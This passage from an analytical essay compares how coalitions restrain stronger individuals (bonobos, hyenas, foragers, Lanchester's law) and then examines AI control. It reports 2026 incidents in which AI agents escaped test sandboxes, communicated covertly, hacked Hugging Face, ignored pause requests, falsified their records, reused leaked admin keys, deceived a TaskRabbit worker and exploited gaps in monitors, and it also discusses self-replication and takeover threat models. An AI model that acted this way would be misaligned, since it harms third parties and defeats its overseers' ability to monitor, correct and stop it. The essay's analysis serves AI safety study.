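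A later comparison, *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, also links female power to males and females having similar bodies and teeth. Females won an average of 92% of contests with males in species that live in pairs, but only 18% in species that live in groups.

Leverage therefore seems to work best for an animal that is already hard to coerce. The king in the earlier example likewise had less reason to make concessions once his soldiers could collect taxes efficiently. If an AI became very good at taking what it wanted, people would have little leverage left and would have to rely on combined force.

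### Female coalitions among bonobos

Bonobos are apes closely related to chimpanzees and humans. Males are larger than females in both bonobos and chimpanzees. A male chimpanzee outranks every female in his community before he is fully grown, but female bonobos often outrank males.

Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, looked for the reason in records from six wild communities, covering 30 years of observation if each community's years are counted separately. The male gave way in 61% of the 1,786 recorded conflicts between a female and a male. The share ranged from 18% in one community and year to 100% in another. This variation let Surbeck and colleagues compare three explanations.

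Females did no better in communities with a higher proportion of males, which counts against one explanation of why some females outrank males. On that explanation, losing makes an animal more likely to lose again, so constant fights among the males in a community with many of them would push some of the losers below the females.

Another explanation is that a male gains less from aggression when several females show signs of fertility at once, because he cannot keep them all to himself. Females did no better in years when this happened often, although an earlier study found that a female was more likely to win against a male while she showed these signs.

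Only the coalition explanation fitted the data. In the communities with detailed records, females directed 85% of their joint attacks at males. Where they attacked together more often, they also won more of their one-on-one conflicts with males. Females in the Kokoalongo community formed a coalition about once every 11 days of observation, and in 2020 every adult female there outranked every male. Females in the Ekalakala community formed one about once every 125 days, and in 2018 the average female there outranked only a third of the males.

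The link between female coalitions and female dominance is a correlation from a small number of communities, and its statistical strength depends on how Surbeck and colleagues set up their model. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* (2008) favoured the explanation based on winning and losing, partly because coalitions are rare compared with fights between two animals. It also suggested that dominance could lead to coalitions, since females who already dominate males may find it easier to join forces against them, and the new data cannot rule this out.

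The rarity of coalitions is a weaker objection, because a male can learn from one bad experience. Surbeck saw males stay away from their community for weeks after females had attacked them. The attacks also rarely did serious damage. Observers recorded 57 attacks against males in two communities between 2016 and 2018, and at most two caused an injury.

Female bonobos usually leave the community they were born in, so most female allies are not close relatives. They are therefore a better model for cooperation among strangers than animals that help only their kin.

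### Expected support among hyenas

Allies may affect the outcome of a fight even when they stay out of it. *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena* (Vullioud, Davidian and colleagues, 2018) analyses 21 years of records from Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, covering 4,133 one-on-one interactions among 748 hyenas from eight clans. For each interaction, an algorithm used family trees and past behaviour to predict which of the two hyenas each of the other clan members would support.

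The hyena with more potential supporters nearly always won a contest, whatever its sex or weight. Leibniz-IZW's *The power of social support* explains that other hyenas did not have to join in, because the outcome depended on how confident each animal was of getting help if needed. Males usually leave home and lose their allies, while females stay among relatives. In clans with many immigrant males, females dominated almost completely, but where many males had stayed at home, males won almost as often as females.

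A lighter hyena with more backers could dominate a heavier one with fewer. Female hyenas are heavier than males on average, so the result does not show a weaker sex combining against a stronger one.

*Evaluating drivers of female dominance in the spotted hyena* (2022) casts doubt on how much support from other hyenas explains female rank. It draws on 30 years of observations of three Kenyan clans and counts the help that hyenas actually received. Females could easily dominate immigrant males without help, and immigrant males did much worse against females even when they had help.

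The teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. A hyena with many relatives nearby might win without help because other hyenas expect her relatives to support her. But males who had stayed in their home clan, and so still had relatives around them, were also more likely than females to submit when attacked. Expected support does not easily explain this difference, so the females' greater aggressiveness probably matters too.

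Support from allies can also keep the strong in place. Leibniz-IZW's *The social inheritance of privilege* (2026) describes a study of eight generations of the Ngorongoro hyenas, in which mothers passed on to their offspring their rank and the earlier access to food that came with it. A low-ranking hyena there has to contend with a high-ranking family's allies as well as its members.

### Foragers who restrain their leaders

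African great apes have clear hierarchies, and so do people in kingdoms and states. But in many communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, the adult men appear to live as political equals. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) tried to explain why.

Other anthropologists had attributed equality to conditions that nobody chose, such as frequent moves between camps, which limit how much wealth people can accumulate. Boehm objected that equality also occurs among settled farmers and herders, so no single such condition explains it. He argued that followers deliberately keep their leaders from dominating them, and called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy.

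His evidence is a survey of other anthropologists' reports on many societies. The most severe political rebuke short of killing was to end a man's leadership, but some groups went further. The !Kung of southern Africa sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. In Australia, the Iliaura got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to a vengeance party from another people. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one person could kill another by stealth at little risk.

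Boehm did not count killings by the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people they believed were sorcerers, because the anthropologist who had studied them did not think they were consciously singling out aggressive men.

The survey is good evidence that groups can control a strong man, since they could correct him as well as kill him. But it is weak evidence of how often they succeed, because anthropologists are more likely to hear about an execution than about a bully whom nobody dared to confront. The men these groups killed were aggressive rather than exceptionally able, and nothing suggests that any of them could plan far better than all his neighbours together.

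Boehm writes in a later book that the weak "must continue such domination" of the strong to stay autonomous and equal, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Christopher Boehm*. He saw a lasting, "potentially explosive political tension" in the arrangement, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*. Chiefs and kings eventually appeared in many places, so the followers did not always keep control.

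### How numbers offset quality

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how much numbers should count in a battle. Suppose that every fighter can attack any enemy, and that each puts enemies out of action at a steady rate. If one side has a fighters of quality p, and the other has b fighters of quality q, then their numbers fall at these rates:

da/dt = -q × b

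db/dt = -p × a

The quantity p × a² - q × b² then stays constant during the battle. If it is positive, the first side still has fighters left when the second has none. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger side strikes more blows and also spreads the enemy's blows over more fighters.

If 1,000 soldiers meet 100 equally good ones, the law predicts that the larger side will destroy the smaller and lose about 5 soldiers. If each of the 100 is ten times as good, the larger side still wins and loses about 51. The 100 would each have to be a hundred times as good to fight to a draw.

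The advantage of numbers shrinks if the larger side arrives in pieces. For one agent against ten opponents, the law gives these figures:

| How the ten opponents arrive | Their total strength | Edge in quality that the one agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| all together | 10² = 100 | 100 times |
| in two groups of five | 2 × 5² = 50 | 50 times |
| in five pairs | 5 × 2² = 20 | 20 times |
| one at a time | 10 × 1² = 10 | 10 times |

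A good planner can therefore save itself a great deal of fighting by keeping its opponents apart.

Battle data give the square law only limited support. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that it could closely reproduce American losses in the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima. But he had daily figures for only one side, and he estimated the quality of both sides from the same battle. Lucas and Turkes (2004) used daily records from both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes. They found that neither the square law nor the usual alternatives fitted well, and that none was consistently best.

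Plowes and Adams (2005) tested the law on fire ants by having groups of different sizes fight. A group's strength rose roughly in proportion to its numbers rather than their square, as expected if the ants mostly fought one-on-one. The hundredfold edge is therefore better read as what one agent would need under conditions ideal for the larger group. In a real fight, an edge much closer to tenfold might be enough.

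The law also assumes that the two sides exchange blows, which may not describe a conflict with an AI. A side that could disable its opponents' communications, or persuade half of them not to fight, might never have to face their full strength. An AI that can copy itself can also increase its numbers, and under the square law, doubling the number of copies adds as much strength as making each copy four times as effective.

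### When the stronger side can plan and persuade

To restrain a stronger individual, the weaker ones had to notice the threat, agree to act without alerting him, and attack without suffering more harm than they could bear. Each of these is harder when the stronger individual also plans better than they do.

In a band of a few dozen people, everyone can see when a man begins to give orders, and they disapprove. But Cheng (2020) proposes that humans evolved to accept people with prestige, whom others follow because they benefit from it, while resisting those who rule by coercion. An AI that gave excellent advice would gain influence in the way people resist least. Many people have publicly warned of this danger, but they might still not recognise when a helpful system has acquired too much authority, and the system might be better than its critics at arguing that it has not.

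Among the Hadza, a killer can easily keep his plan secret because he needs no accomplices and his target cannot read his messages. Female bonobos don't need secrecy, because others can simply join an attack already under way. People trying to stop an AI that runs in several countries would need help from many strangers, whom they would normally find and organise by phone and computer. If the AI could read those messages, it would know about the plan before most of the people involved did. They could meet in person instead, but that would be slow.

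The harm people risk by striking a target depends on what it can do afterwards and on how much they need it. Boehm notes that killing an aggressive man is much riskier in societies with feuds, because his clan may take revenge, though his own clan can kill him without starting a feud. Switching off an AI that ran hospitals and power stations could harm the people who did it even if the AI never retaliated. It also might not end the threat, as killing a man does, because the AI might have copies elsewhere.

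A threat of joint action can work without a fight, as it seems to among the Ngorongoro hyenas, but only if the stronger side believes it. An AI that understood people well might see that a coalition was too divided to act, or it might see that the coalition was serious and back down, so its better judgement would not always work against people.

The stronger party can also find allies. The men Boehm describes were vulnerable because they had no bodyguards or loyal police. A king has both, so he is far harder to remove than one strong man. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with an army made up almost entirely of local allies. An AI could look for human allies by offering money or help against their rivals. It might also cooperate with other AI systems, as hundreds of AI agents did in an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

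Boehm's own explanation makes this a serious problem for the objection. He writes that people who would otherwise be subordinates are "clever enough to form a large and united political coalition". If cleverness makes coalitions possible, an agent much cleverer than people should be better at building them, and at breaking up those that form against it. It would still need something to offer its allies, and some people would refuse whatever it offered.

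The objection succeeds against a simple version of the second premise, in which the more capable individual always wins. A single AI somewhat cleverer than any person could still lose to many people acting together, much as a large male bonobo can lose to a group of smaller females. The premise has to be about whole groups, including the allies each side can attract and keep united.

In the bonobo, hyena and forager cases, however, the individuals differed only modestly in ability. The gap between humans and gorillas is much larger, and the gorillas' numbers have not helped them. Hundreds of thousands of western lowland gorillas live in forests where people hunt in small parties, but a hunting party never faces more than one group at a time. Gorillas cannot warn other groups that hunters are coming or agree with them on what to do. People can do both, so they are much better placed than gorillas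 to resist an AI together, provided they start before it can stop them.

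## AI systems and the people who run them

Evidence about AI and control can now come from real incidents as well as comparisons. In 2026 AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools) repeatedly got out of the closed environments in which companies were testing them, and hundreds of them broke into another company's computers. These incidents are evidence about whether AI still needs people and how quickly people act when something goes wrong. They can't settle whether much less capable agents can control much more capable ones, because none of these AI agents was far more capable than people overall.

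### What AI systems need from people

Butler expected machines to be kind to people for as long as they needed people to feed and repair them. AI systems in 2026 still need people for both. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until specialised chips run it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The chips run in data centres, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. People have to pay for all this, and people decide which files, accounts and tools the AI may use.

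Chips also break. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 of them, and in one 54-day period training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and that software handled the other interruptions.

People eventually have to replace an AI's broken parts, but it could run for a long time without repairs. If 9% of its remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced any, it would still have 62% of them after five years. A power cut would stop it far sooner than chip failures would.

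| What an AI needs | Who supplies it | How soon a loss would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | power companies | at once, or within days if there are backup generators |
| Permissions | the company running the AI | at once, unless the AI can get round the restriction |
| Money | customers and investors | when the next bill is due |
| Repairs | technicians | over months and years |
| New chips | a few manufacturers | over years |

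An AI needs help from only some people, though. Cortés needed local allies to defeat the Aztecs, but he did not need help from the Aztecs themselves. Similarly, an AI that had copied itself onto rented computers abroad would need electricity from one power company, which might not know what it was powering. People would have leverage over such an AI only if those who could cut it off knew about it and were willing to act.

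### Acting without a body

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a body is only one way to affect the world, and that software connections, communication networks, organisations and human operators are others. This is a reply to people who doubt that software could threaten anyone, since it has no hands to fire a gun or lock a door and anybody can unplug it.

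Software attacks have had physical effects for years. In December 2015, hackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within hours, partly because they could drive to substations and work the switches by hand.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that cyberattacks can in principle lead to disasters in almost every other domain. He also notes that many people consider their effects so far small and reversible, and that cyberattacks played a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. An agent that acts only through networks can therefore do harm, but it may not be able to defeat people who still have physical control of the equipment.

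An AI can also act through people. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, its model GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do errands, claimed to have poor eyesight, and got the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep software out. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people filled the shelves at its request. The shop lost money. A website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks, though a Wired reporter who signed up found that the work was mostly promotion for AI start-ups.

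These are small errands, and nobody did anything dangerous for an AI. But people who do errands for strangers seldom ask what the errands are for, and a dangerous plan can consist mostly of harmless-looking steps. Persuasion probably wouldn't be the obstacle either, since AI systems were far better than professional canvassers at raising donations.

Robots would reduce an AI's need to hire people. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, but most repeat a narrow set of movements in a factory. An AI that took them over could stop a car plant, but it could not use them to repair a power station. *Physical AI* (October 2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, described general physical ability as something the field still had to advance toward from "narrow automation". It lists reliability, working in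 real time, and transferring skills from simulation to the real world among the difficulties.

AI's lack of a body therefore suggests that it still needs people, but it is a poor reason to think that AI cannot hurt them. Until robots can mine, build and repair, an AI that destroyed its human helpers would also lose its supply of electricity and parts.

### Why intelligence alone is not enough

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a high score on a reasoning test is, by itself, weak evidence of how dangerous a system is. They distinguish a system's cognitive capability from its autonomy, its resources, the authority people have given it, and its coordination with other systems and institutions.

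Suppose a model advises a company's accountant on which bills to pay. The company then gives it access to the bank account, later lets it pay bills without approval, and finally runs a hundred copies that share their work. The model is no cleverer at the end than at the start, but it can do far more damage. Sienicki and Sienicki express the idea as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here P is effective power, c is cognitive capability, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is delegated authority, k is coordination, and η is the surroundings, including any safeguards. The paper does not specify the function F, so nobody can calculate a risk from it. The paper also stresses that increasing any one factor does not necessarily increase the danger. For example, coordination can improve oversight.

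This, like Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, gives people several ways to make a system safer without making it less capable. Sienicki and Sienicki also explain how such limits fail. A system may have technical access that nobody meant to authorise, and operators may widen its role over time. A reviewer who approves every payment without the time or knowledge to examine it provides little protection.

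However, the factors affect one another. An AI that is good at finding flaws in software can use that skill to gain access nobody gave it, then use the access to coordinate with other copies of itself. A more capable AI's power therefore depends less on what people have chosen to grant it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. This is different from the capability gap between two agents. The capability-control gap grows whenever AI improves faster than the means of controlling it. Its growth does not necessarily mean that people have lost control, because their safeguards may have been stronger than needed. People can also lose control of a system that is less capable than they are overall.

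### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

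Without any person telling them to, AI agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other, then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

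METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was marked so that they could fool the marking system, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. Either way, they were trying to pass a test, which required no drive to dominate anyone. They also misunderstood the marking, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents formed something like a coalition. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Another hesitated, then continued after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some of the agents were disposed to respect limits, but this did not protect Hugging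 Face because hundreds of others continued the attack.

METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more material than they could read. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, although METR says it identified in the report every removal that was important to the conclusions.

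### When people noticed and what they did

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come mainly from its August 2026 technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet | The people who handled the July alert did not grasp that the agents were communicating |
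| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a test | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and broken into it | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was under attack | Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents and to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
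| 25 July | OpenAI was still investigating | It stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI found another version of the model still running | It shut that version down |

OpenAI learned what the agents had done with internet access 12 days after they regained it on 8 July, and about eight weeks after its own staff saw the first signs. Within hours of understanding the problem, OpenAI had removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. People had the means to stop the agents throughout, but did not know they needed to.

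Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told the police, although it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

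Part of the delay arose because OpenAI had not run its monitors on these tests. These were AI systems that checked other agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be too favourable, because the estimate is for its current monitors, which OpenAI has improved with knowledge of the incident. Still, the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a weaker monitor would plausibly have caught them.

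The agents sometimes tried to hide. They believed the marking system would read their records, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records it evaluated. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a digital key the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. So a later agent could benefit from an earlier one's work even if someone had switched the earlier one off.

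The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days. The company's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, according to California's later complaint, as reported in Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

### Other incidents

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, so the public learned of some of these break-ins about three months late. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case, which Anthropic found in September. OpenAI disclosed the same month that its agents had probed US government websites over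 the summer, according to the Associated Press.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an incident, because a blocked attempt to open a website is very different from a break-in. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of that activity happened before the organisations could have known to look for it.

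### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, Heath reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI described the cost of the work only in general terms, as "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

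Under new rules at OpenAI, when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause whatever caused the alert. OpenAI hopes eventually to have shutdowns that need no human decision.

An early test of these changes came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If that is true and the alert was one of the most severe, the response took about four times as long as the new rule allowed. It was still faster than the response in July, which took days.

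OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported, and this time kept the training environments off the internet. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from these environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. OpenAI said the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

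METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that, in a review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop its most advanced systems when it decides to, but weaker evidence about what would happen if stopping were expensive. The main model in the July attack was a research prototype without customers, so OpenAI could shut it down without interrupting anyone's business. Both pauses were also short, and a company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead to competitors that did not.

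Public authorities have moved more slowly. In August, 15 US states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of the incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem.

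California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court might count violations differently. The state's request for an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices probably matters more. OpenAI has begun giving outside researchers access to its internal systems, but Inc. Russia reports that one of the groups, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

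### Less dependence on particular people

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI could keep itself running without its developer's help. It separately tests the skills an escape would require, rather than asking a model to escape. These skills include obtaining money and computers, copying a model's files, setting up the copy elsewhere and keeping it running.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 paper on self-replication from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the best model tested succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 kinds of task when given ten attempts at each. The model could rent computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but it had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It had not seen a model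 try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

These results are old for this field, and a model that succeeds at separate tasks may not be able to do them all in sequence while someone is trying to stop it. But the Hugging Face agents showed some of the same skills when they found login details on the internet and used other people's accounts to store their files.

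Even a perfect ability to replicate would free an AI only from its developer, because every copy would still need chips, electricity and someone to repair the hardware. But people could no longer switch the AI off with one decision. They would have to find each copy and persuade the owner of the computer it ran on to act, and an owner whom the copy was paying would have a financial reason not to.

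AI systems are also taking over some of the work that people do for them. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure covers work done on computers, but AI still needs people for physical work such as pouring the concrete for a data centre, and will probably depend on them for that longer than for writing its software.

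### When people need the AI

People can also come to need AI so much that they are unwilling to switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. If an AI handles a bank's payments or a hospital's drug orders, stopping it may do serious harm, even when letting it run would do more.

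Suppose a hospital group suspects that the AI managing its drug orders has a fault that would cause $500 million in damage if the AI kept running. Switching the AI off would cost $1 million if the group has trained staff and a paper system ready, and $50 million if it doesn't. The group should therefore switch the AI off if the chance of a fault is above 0.2% in the first case, but only if it is above 10% in the second. The switch works equally well in both cases, but without a backup, the chance of a fault has to be fifty times higher to justify using it.

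Gathering that much evidence takes time, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert even though very few people depended on it. A hospital would have much stronger reasons to hope that an alarm was false. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this outcome is inevitable, since organisations can keep independent backup systems, retain people who know the work, and practise switching over. But those precautions cost money every year and look wasteful while the AI works well. Kulveit and colleagues expect whole societies to lose influence through similar choices.

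The people responsible for controlling AI now depend on AI to help them do it. OpenAI uses AI to monitor its agents and to search for flaws in its sandboxes, and METR used AI to read what the agents had written. This makes sense because no team of people could read everything the agents produce, but the AI monitors may share the agents' blind spots.

### What might change with far more capable AI

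The July attack is better evidence that people failed to act than that they were unable to. People could see the first warnings, useful monitors already existed, and OpenAI acted within hours once it understood the problem. In a later test, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software setup that its customers get. An optimist can reasonably expect companies to respond better next time.

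One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one people get. The incidents of 2026 came to light because the agents overloaded a service, left accounts behind and wrote down their plans. A much more capable system that wanted to avoid correction would have good reason not to make these mistakes, so a long period without incidents could mean either that the safeguards were working or that the AI had become better at getting around them.

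The claim that a far more capable AI would be harder to stop is an inference about systems that do not exist yet. The agents of 2026 were trying to pass a test, and there is no good evidence that they cared about being switched off. A far more capable AI might not care either, and it could then be as easy to stop as they were. Monitoring may also improve as AI systems become more capable.

An AI's physical dependence on people is probably the advantage they would keep longest. Even an AI that could break into any computer could not make a chip without a factory and its workers. But this dependence is not enough to give people control, because they may also need the AI, and the outcome then depends partly on who can hold out longer. An AI might manage for years without new chips, while a hospital that relied on it might not manage for a day. Cutting off the electricity would stop the AI first,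 but if the same data centres ran the hospital's systems, whoever cut it off would have to be willing to stop those too.
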